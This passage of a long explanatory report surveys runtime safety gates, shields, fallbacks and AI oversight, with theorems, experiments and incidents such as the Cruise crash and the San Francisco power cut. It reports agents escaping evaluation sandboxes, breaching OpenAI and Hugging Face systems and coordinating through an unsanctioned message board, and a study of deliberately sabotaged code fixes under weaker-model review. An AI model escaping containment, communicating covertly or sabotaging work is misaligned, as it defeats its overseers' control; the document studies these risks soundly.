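The allowance can also shrink with each step, so that the total stays finite however long the agent runs. For example, dividing 6ε/π² by 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on gives allowances that add up to ε. If ε is 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.6%, but the thousandth only about six in a billion. The shield therefore becomes stricter over time, and the backup policy is likely to take over more often.

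Such small risks depend on the extreme tails of the model's predictions, which are hard to check. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the machine's motion has no sudden jumps, that the model's error margins are accurate, and that its predictions follow a bell curve. They tested the last assumption by drawing 5,000 samples at each predicted step. In the basic obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 steps failed the test, though they note that the approximate sampling method could be the cause. Even if every step had passed, the test would provide little evidence about events rarer than 1 in 10,000.

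The ellipsoids also seem too small to contain the intended probability. Their size comes from the one-dimensional bell curve, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a risk of 1 in 10,000. That is correct for a single limit, such as a maximum angle, at a single moment. But in four dimensions, as in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an ellipsoid of this size contains only about 99.2% of the distribution. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, so the true risk could be lower than 0.8%, but the proof requires the ellipsoid to contain 99.99%.

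The researchers tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. At the end of training, its safety rate was 100% on all ten, above the 90% to 99% that the theorem guaranteed. An agent trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour but no shield had a safety rate of zero on four of the tasks. But early in training, when the Gaussian process had little data, the shield let some violations through.

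In the hardest task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling. It never fell, but the shield overruled the agent at every step, so this was entirely due to the backup policy. The researchers had derived that policy from the simulator's dynamics. Designing it therefore required knowledge of how the robot moves, even though the agent did not need that knowledge.

### Passing on a risk budget

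*Probabilistic shields* can avoid the growing sum if they have the probability of every outcome. Such a shield keeps a budget, the probability of a breach that it may still allow, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. It allows an action if each next state's budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, does not exceed the current budget.

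For instance, suppose the risk budget is 5% and an action leads to a harmless state nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, it leads to a state where even the best behaviour carries a 30% risk. The average risk is 3%, so the shield can allow the action and still has 2 percentage points to distribute. The total risk stays within 5% however many steps follow.

The exact probabilities are rarely known, and using estimates instead can make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a set of models. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. The set contains every model whose probabilities fall within these intervals. The shield allows an action only if the budget is sufficient under the worst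 model in the set.

If the true probabilities lie in the set, the shield keeps any agent within the risk limit. The experiments used intervals chosen to make this true with 95% confidence, which leaves up to a 5% chance that the guarantee does not apply. With a risk limit of 1%, the overall probability of a breach could be close to 6%, and most of that risk would come from the assumption that the set contains the true probabilities. Higher confidence requires more samples or wider intervals, and wider intervals make the shield more restrictive.

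Sampling alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 10,000 trials, a 95% confidence interval still allows a probability as high as about 0.04%. The shield's guarantee therefore depends on assuming that we know either which outcomes are possible or the lowest probability that any possible outcome can have. The shield may not account for a rare disaster if it is missing from the list of possible outcomes or less likely than the assumed minimum. The simulator must also match the real environment in everything relevant to safety.

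The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields based on a single best estimate often fell short with small or moderate samples, although they frequently earned more reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so no single evaluation could distinguish a 1% breach rate from zero.

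### Learning the fallback as well

If nobody can supply a backup policy, the system can try to learn one. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a method, ProSh, that trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. Cost is a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour. The backup policy picks the action with the lowest estimate. When the agent's choices would exceed the cost budget, the shield mixes in the backup action often enough to bring the expected cost within budget.

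The limit applies to the average cost, not to each run. An agent that takes a costly action half the time can satisfy it, even though every run with that action goes over the limit. The critic's errors weaken the guarantee further. If its estimates are never off by more than Δ, and each step's cost counts γ times as much as the previous one's, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ).

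With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be as high as 20. A budget of 10 would then guarantee only that the expected cost stays below 30.

The excess disappears if the critic's error falls to zero. In a problem small enough for a table to hold every state and action, this happens with sufficient exploration. For neural networks, the known results require further conditions, such as a training error that falls to zero. These results don't help early in training, when the critic has learned almost nothing. The researchers suggest future work on a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, so that even early training is safe.

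The researchers tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two tasks that restricted the robot's speed. On two that required the robot to circle within a boundary, it stayed within the limit only after a few steps. The two hardest tasks required the robot to avoid hazards on its way to a goal. In one of them, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the researchers still classed the result as unsafe.

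Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, a later paper, limit the probability of a breach instead of the average cost. Their system trains one policy to earn reward and a separate backup policy only to avoid breaches. The backup policy doesn't have to be the best possible, but it must already be safe enough from every starting state, and the risks allowed at each step must again add up to no more than the total. An untrained backup policy may fail the first condition. The shield must also be able to calculate the risk of each action, and the system has three ways to do this:

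| What the system has | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|
| The exact probability of every outcome | From the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | After enough visits to every combination of state and action, with high confidence |
| A direct estimate of the risk, without a model | Once the estimates have converged |

In the second case, with 100 states, four actions, dangers that show up within 10 steps, a 1% error in the risk estimate and a 1% chance of missing that target, the formula gives about a billion visits to each combination of state and action. This is a worst-case figure that leaves out a constant factor the theorem doesn't specify, and far fewer visits may be enough in practice. However, the combinations include the dangerous actions that the shield is meant to block, so to satisfy the theorem, someone has to try those actions many times or get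 the data from a simulator.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version of their system with ProbShield, an earlier probabilistic shield that passes on a risk budget. Both had the true probabilities. The table shows how often each followed the safety rule.

| Task | Required | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% |
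| Grid world with bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The two shortfalls are within the margin of error, and RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. When the system had to learn the risks, it still reached the required safety level on almost all tasks, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments. But those figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out earlier training, when a learned fallback is least reliable.

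## When does a guarantee hold whatever the untrusted component does?

A good gate lets engineers replace the untrusted component without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues proved a theorem about when this is legitimate, with Simplex architectures and shields as special cases. The theorem covers any source of proposals, even one that studies the gate and tries again after every refusal. It also covers gates that must estimate the state of the world from noisy sensors.

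### Three conditions

At each step, the gate works out a set of actions that it is willing to admit. If the untrusted component proposes one of them, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Call an action unsafe if it breaks the safety rule or leads outside the recoverable set. The guarantee then has three conditions:

- *No way round the gate.* The untrusted component can affect the world only through actions that the gate has admitted.
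- *A certified fallback.* Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback keeps the system safe when it takes over. The chance that this certificate is wrong is at most η (eta).
- *A clean set.* The admitted set contains no unsafe action at all, except with a probability of at most α₁ at the first step, α₂ at the second, and so on, whatever has happened before.

Over T steps,

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

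The proof extends the one for the Simplex switching rule. If the certificate is right and every set is clean, the system takes either a safe admitted action or a safe fallback action at each step, whichever action the untrusted component picks from the set, so it never leaves the recoverable set. Harm requires a wrong certificate or at least one unclean set, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures.

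With 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-million risk at each step, and an η of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.2%, and the fallback contributes half of it.

No weaker condition can replace the third. If a set has a 5% chance of containing an unsafe action, some possible component would propose that action whenever the set contained it, so the worst-case chance of an unsafe proposal across all components is exactly 5%. A less able component might never find the action, but a guarantee that relied on this would no longer hold for its replacement.

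The sum grows with every step, as it did for the shield with a learned model of motion. Wan, Xie and colleagues avoid this growth by having the gate track a range of possible states, built to contain the true state for the entire run except with probability Γ (gamma). The gate allows only actions that are safe in every state in the range. If it checks this by exact computation, the check adds no risk, and the bound for the run is Γ + η.

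That range is easy to set too narrow. Suppose an engineer puts a 95% margin of error around each of 13 measured quantities. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 true values lie within their margins is only 51%. To raise that chance to 95%, the engineer has to widen each margin from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations.

The margins must also hold for every possible component. Margins derived from known limits on sensor noise do, but margins calibrated with one particular controller may not, because a new controller can take the machine into situations the calibration data never covered. Engineers would then have to recheck the state estimates each time they changed the controller, which is some of the work the theorem was supposed to save them.

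### Checking proposals one at a time

Many AI systems have a gate that tests each proposal as it arrives, with a known error rate per test. This gives a much weaker guarantee than certifying a set. Suppose the gate admits 5% of unsafe proposals, the component keeps making unsafe proposals until one passes, and the tests err independently. The chance that an unsafe action gets through within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty.

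Independence is neither the best case nor the worst:

| Unsafe proposals tried | All tests err together | Tests err independently | No two tests err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

With a certified set, the guarantee doesn't depend on how many proposals the component makes. If the set for a given step has a 5% chance of containing an unsafe action, the component can make a thousand proposals in that step and the risk of taking an unsafe action is still at most 5%.

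A program without ill intent has the same effect if it generates answers until one passes, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this loop as how real systems built on language models run. The damage depends on the generator. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a gate accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and 90% of the generator's answers are correct, only about 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the same gate, on a hard task where 1% of the generator's answers are correct, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

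The error rate may not stay the same either. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 older language models passed a fixed set of tests. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much more capable GPT-4o. Iyengar sensibly concludes that people must measure a checker's error rate again whenever the generator changes, so this kind of gate loses the advantage of a freely replaceable generator.

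Asking more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges shared fewer blind spots, majority voting cut that share by a quarter.

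The standard statistical remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tries. In simulations for *ProxyGuard* (2026), a method for auditing programs that release randomized data, separate tests of 20 candidates approved an invalid one in 44.0% of searches. A correction for multiple tests reduced this to 1.94%. But to keep the overall risk at 5% across fifty tries, each test may wrongly admit only about 0.1% of unsafe proposals, and the designer has to know the number of tries in advance. If there is no limit on tries, the error allowed per test must keep shrinking, as it did for the shield.

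Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines how useful such a gate remains when a system keeps proposing changes to itself. Suppose the false-admission rates over a million proposals are allowed to total at most 1, or one in a million each. By Scrivens's calculation, even the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes. A checker that accepts only changes it can prove safe would accept about 500,000, if it can find proofs for half of them.

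The size of the gap depends heavily on how good the classifier is. The figure of 87 is for a classifier whose scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves only one standard deviation apart. At four standard deviations, the same formula gives about 226,000. The comparison also assumes that a proof-based checker exists. Scrivens built one for small changes to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It accepted 35% of safe changes, but at the larger of the two sizes tested, its guarantee depended on estimated constants.

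### When the gate cannot see enough

A gate that refuses everything never admits an unsafe action, but it is useless. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, therefore calls for two error rates: the share of bad work a gate accepts and the share of good work it rejects. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that when observations are poor, the two rates combined cannot fall below some minimum.

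Consider an action that is safe in one state of the world and unsafe in another. Three numbers matter:

- *false admission*, the chance that the gate admits the action in the state where it is unsafe
- *lost usefulness*, the chance that the gate refuses it in the state where it is safe
- *distinguishability*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event the gate could observe. It is 0 if the observations carry no information about which state is the real one, and 1 if they always settle the matter.

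For every possible gate,

false admission + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1.

The proof is short. Suppose the gate admits the action at most 5% of the time in the unsafe state, and the distinguishability of the safe and unsafe states is 0.10. The gate's decision depends only on what it observes, so its chance of admitting the action can differ between the two states by at most 0.10. It therefore admits the action at most 15% of the time in the safe state, and loses at least 85% of the useful behaviour.

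The car with uncertain brakes shows how this could happen. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, driving on for another second leaves 40 m, which is enough only on a dry road. Suppose a road sensor reports "dry" on 15% of dry roads and 5% of wet ones, and is otherwise silent. A gate that lets the car drive on only after a "dry" report makes false admissions on exactly 5% of wet roads and brakes needlessly on 85% of dry ones. No gate using this sensor could reduce both errors, even if the gate were a very capable AI.

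A system can still be safe if it can't determine which state it is in. The car could brake at once, which is safe on either road, or its designers could forbid driving in the rain, but each option gives up something useful.

More measurements help if the sensor responds to the difference at all. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed when the noise follows a bell curve. Keeping false admission at 5% and lost usefulness at 10% requires the combined readings for the two states to lie at least 2.93 standard deviations apart. If one measurement separates the states by a tenth of a standard deviation, the gate needs 857 independent measurements, because the separation grows only with the square root of their number. At 20 measurements a second, the car would travel 857 m before the gate had enough.

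Their paper also proves that a gate may distinguish two states perfectly and still be unable to certify an action. Suppose a crane can lift safely only if the load is light enough for the current wind, and it has an excellent scale but no wind gauge. The scale can distinguish a light load in calm air from a heavy load in a gale. But it cannot rule out a light load in a gale, which would be unsafe to lift, so the gate cannot certify the lift, however often it weighs the load.

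Observations take time, so it makes sense to save them for the actions that most need them. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed a gate on this principle for robots that maintain a Moon base using plans from a foundation model. The gate lets reversible actions go ahead on the model's assumptions, because a mistake only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition by measurement or by checking with Earth, and neither the model's claims nor the base's inventory records count as verification. Pulling a module out of a live power unit, for example, is irreversible because it ruins the connector.

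Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action goes ahead on a false precondition, whatever the model proposes, if the measurements are correct and the list of irreversible actions is complete. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the gate allowed no hazardous actions, while a rule of acting on unverified assumptions allowed a hazardous action in 7% of trials. The median run with the gate took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verified every action.

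### An isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a powerful internal-only one. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board.

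OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards and had not claimed that the theorem applied to them. But the incident shows that any such guarantee fails if its first condition, that there is no way round the gate, is false. If a component gets round the gate with probability p, the chance of harm is at least p times the chance that it then does something unsafe. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer guarantees anything, including a limit on that second chance. An agent that escapes 1% of the time and always does damage when it escapes causes harm at least 1% of the time, even if every admitted set is clean and the fallback is perfect.

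OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) why such tests give limited assurance. Normal users don't notice a flaw that opens an unwanted path because they aren't looking for one, and proving that no such path exists requires anticipating every possible threat. In the July tests, the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

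OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, although OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind before testing them on it. Even if it is right, an alert to staff is weaker than the theorem's gate, which stops an action before it happens.

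Ordinary deployments can fail the same condition without any break-in. An agent may need its own password or access key for some tool. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), which presents a design for governing AI agents, notes that the guarantee no longer applies if the agent can use that credential without going through a checkpoint.

A clean set stays clean whichever component chooses from it, but the no-bypass condition can depend on how capable the untrusted component is, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk, called it a "losing battle" to rely on securing test environments alone when the agents will be much more capable in six months.

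## Is there always a safe action to fall back on?

The theorem by Wan, Xie and colleagues requires a fallback that engineers have certified in advance. Certification is easiest if the machine has a *safe resting state*, a condition it can stay in indefinitely without harming anyone. A robot arm behind a factory fence usually has one, because it can stop and stay still. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its backup controller has to keep flying until someone or something lands the plane. The fallback must therefore solve much of the original problem.

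Many machines can be shut down safely only under some conditions. A nuclear reactor still gives off about 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down, and will overheat without cooling. The artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues simulated has only one fallback, which is to switch off the insulin pump. That is the right response to too much insulin, but it becomes dangerous within hours for a person with type 1 diabetes.

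A car can fall back on stopping, but how safe that is depends heavily on the circumstances, as two incidents in San Francisco show.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, braked hard, and stopped less than two seconds later with her trapped underneath. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again to pull out of the traffic lane. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet. It stopped only because her body was making the wheels slip, which the software treated as a mechanical failure. She survived with severe injuries.

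The pull-over was a fallback that Cruise had programmed for side impacts, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a resting state. But this collision was frontal, and the software had misclassified it as a side impact. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this rule because the city had complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic, though this is not in the investigators' report.

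The car had two fallbacks, staying put and pulling over, and either could be right after a collision. The software that chose between them had just lost track of the pedestrian. Certifying each fallback separately would miss this problem, because the choice depends on perception, which is least reliable when something has already gone wrong.

The car asked Cruise's remote staff for guidance but did not wait for an answer. By the time they connected, the car was partway through the manoeuvre, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department charged that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator. Koopman points out that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting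 a pedestrian would have avoided the dragging.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person works only if the person answers. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for a reply before moving. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that replies usually come promptly. But at about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m.

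A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting, and a new request takes nearly 14 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At the substation where the power cut began, firefighters had to move a car before more units could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

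Most of the cars handled the outage well. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. That may explain the traffic as a whole, but it does not explain what happened with the ambulance.

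One car that stops for a few minutes does little harm. The trouble came when many cars stopped at the same time and needed the same few people to get them moving again. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or a large fire. A certificate for a single car doesn't cover this risk, because it takes the other cars and the remote staff as given.

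Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in help requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also means the cars act without human help more often in the conditions where they used to request it.

### Braking hard

A car that stops too abruptly can cause a crash, even if it stops in the right place. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss automatic emergency braking, a simple radar-based system that engineers can verify thoroughly for a narrow task such as avoiding forward collisions on highways. They list objections to relying on it: it can trigger when there is no danger, it brakes hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, and it may cause a rear-end collision.

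Suppose the car in the earlier braking example is on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s within 25 m. Another car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the first car brakes fully and the second driver reacts one second later and brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first after about 2.4 seconds, while moving 8 m/s faster. Until the collision, the first car was on course to stop within its guaranteed distance. If it had braked at 4 m/s² instead, the second driver would have stopped in time.

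Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding an intermediate safety system that acts earlier and more gently than the emergency brake. If the main system misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the intermediate system could change lanes before emergency braking is needed. It would use machine learning, so engineers could not verify it to the same standard as the brake. But it would be there to make emergency braking rarer, and the safety argument would still depend on the brake.

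### Handing control to a pilot

A human is often the last fallback for a machine without a resting state. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), designers who partly automated tasks such as driving and medical diagnosis have often treated human oversight as a central safeguard.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 is one of the most closely studied failures of this arrangement. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than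 four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The automation worked as its designers intended when it detected that it could not rely on its sensors and handed control to the co-pilots, who were the fallback. The readings recovered within about a minute, and holding a normal pitch and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They also took over in the dark, with alarms sounding and the same faulty readings that had made the autopilot disconnect.

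The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to handle the situations that designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest, and takes away the routine practice that would prepare them. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice they get. A pilot's good performance on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how well that pilot will perform when they have to take over from the automation.

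### Refusing, doing nothing and switching off

A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse a request. This prevents any harm the answer might have done, but refusing can also do harm, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose. For AI agents that act on computers, the usual fallback is to stop. Stopping is probably harmless if the agent hasn't yet started moving a company's records, but stopping halfway may leave two incomplete copies, in which case it may be safer to finish the job or undo it.

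*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows how much they value the action, written u, but the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0. If the human decides rationally, letting them decide is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off immediately. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Letting the human decide is worth 5 on average, because the human stops the bad action and allows the good one.

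Now suppose the robot is flying an aircraft, and switching it off is worth −20. A rational human would allow even the bad action, because a loss of 10 is better than a loss of 20. Waiting is then worth 0, the same as acting at once. The theorem still holds, since waiting is no worse, but the off switch no longer protects anyone. The switch is useful only if turning the robot off is better than letting it do the harm the human wants to prevent.

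### Deferring to a mentor

Another fallback is to let someone more trustworthy take the next step. Cohen and Hutter proved a theorem about this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent, which needs unlimited computing power, works like this:

1. It considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns.
2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold.
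3. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan whose worst result is best.
4. At some steps it defers to a *mentor*, a human or a policy that people already consider safe, and learns from what happens.

If the threshold is high enough, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. The first result is possible because nobody has seen the new event, so the observations so far fit a model in which the event ends all future reward as well as they fit the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking that model into account.

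The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that these include enough pessimistic models. The proof doesn't guarantee that the mentor is safe. If the mentor causes a disaster, that disaster has a precedent, so the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The mentor must also be available when the agent asks, and the situation must allow time for an answer. Waymo's cars could not rely on this during the power cut.

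The agent also has to ask its mentor for help often enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe can approach the mentor's, while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero.

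That makes the mentor the standard of safety. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has the same risk.

### A default action with no harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a guarantee for systems in which weaker AI models oversee a stronger one. The guarantee depends on a *baseline action*, a cautious default that must be available at every decision.

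The stronger model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. Each overseer also scores the actions, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how cautious the system is. After each decision, the system observes how much harm resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then changes λ by η × (harm − α), where α is the rate of harm the designers will accept and η controls the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the system more cautious, and a harmless decision makes it slightly less so.

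Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* a weight high enough that the system always picks the baseline. After n decisions,

average harm ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. Once λ reaches λ*, the system picks the baseline, which causes no harm, so λ falls again and can never rise much above λ*. Since λ rises when harm exceeds the target, a limit on λ also limits how far total harm can exceed the target.

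The last term matters in short runs. If λ* − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.3, this term adds 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.1 after 11,000.

All of this assumes that the baseline never causes harm. Suppose it causes harm 10% of the time and the target is 5%. The system responds to the harm by raising λ, which pushes it further towards the baseline. It ends up choosing the baseline every time and causing harm at twice the permitted rate. The more general theorem that Overman and Bayati build on has a slightly weaker requirement. With a target of 5%, the baseline could cause harm at most once in any 20 consecutive decisions, but someone would still have to establish that it stays within that limit.

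In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software bugs. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of coming from an agent secretly instructed to add a security flaw. The quickest fix, which served as the baseline, never came from such an agent. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the fixes.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Sabotaged fixes chosen | Bugs solved |
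|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage close to the target. But the baseline counts as harmless only because the experiment defines harm as deliberate sabotage. The baseline failed to solve 88% of the bugs, and these failures counted as zero harm, as would any flaw it introduced by accident.

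Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline. With a target of 10%, the rate of sabotage stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. They conclude that the method does not need an oracle to specify the baseline. That conclusion seems too strong, because at least two of the three fixes were always free of deliberate sabotage, so the test could not show what happens when every option is harmful.

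Their second experiment comes closer to that case. It used text-based adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. The games often have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the system counted only violations beyond that number. With a target of 10%, the measured rate in one game was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. But if every available action involves a betrayal, the least bad one still scores zero. The guarantee then covers only avoidable harm, and total harm could be much higher.

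The method also has to observe harm to learn from it, and a long-run average gives little reassurance if the first failure is irrecoverable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Safer than the alternative

One reply to these cases is that a fallback only needs to be safer than what the untrusted component was about to do. Braking too hard, for example, is better than hitting a child. This standard is reasonable, and it is the only one available for an aircraft in flight, but it is harder to apply than it sounds.

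The gate also raises false alarms. Suppose the untrusted component would have caused an accident in a fraction q of the cases where the fallback takes over, and the fallback causes an equally bad accident with probability f each time. The fallback reduces accidents only if f is less than q. If 20 of every 1,000 alarms are real and f is 1%, the fallback prevents 20 accidents and causes about 10. If engineers then improve the untrusted component until only 2 of every 1,000 alarms are real, the same fallback prevents 2 accidents and still causes about 10.

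The comparison also depends on who makes it. In the adventure games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent under oversight, and separate copies of it counted the violations that determined the baseline action. In San Francisco, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. By that measure the fallback worked well. Waymo cautioned that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and said it could not speculate about the experience of first responders. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers its own records a serious undercount, because staff were busy with the emergency. It also has no access to data on where each stop happened and how long it lasted, which Waymo treats as confidential. So neither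 Waymo nor SFMTA could say how much harm the stops caused, let alone compare it with the harm the cars would have done by driving on without confirmation.

Finally, an action that is safer for the next few seconds may be worse over an hour. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a simulated car that had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They gave it faulty high-level commands that were often harmless moment to moment but ruined the mission later. A Simplex system that checked only for immediate driving hazards detected none of these problems, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no safety system. With another system of this kind, which fell back about 50 times per run, the car completed 40%. With a monitor that also predicted whether the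 rest of the mission was still possible, it completed 73%, and restricted-area violations fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per run. The monitor could do this only because the designers had specified what the mission required, including which areas were restricted.

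## Why would a weaker AI model be trusted to watch a stronger one?

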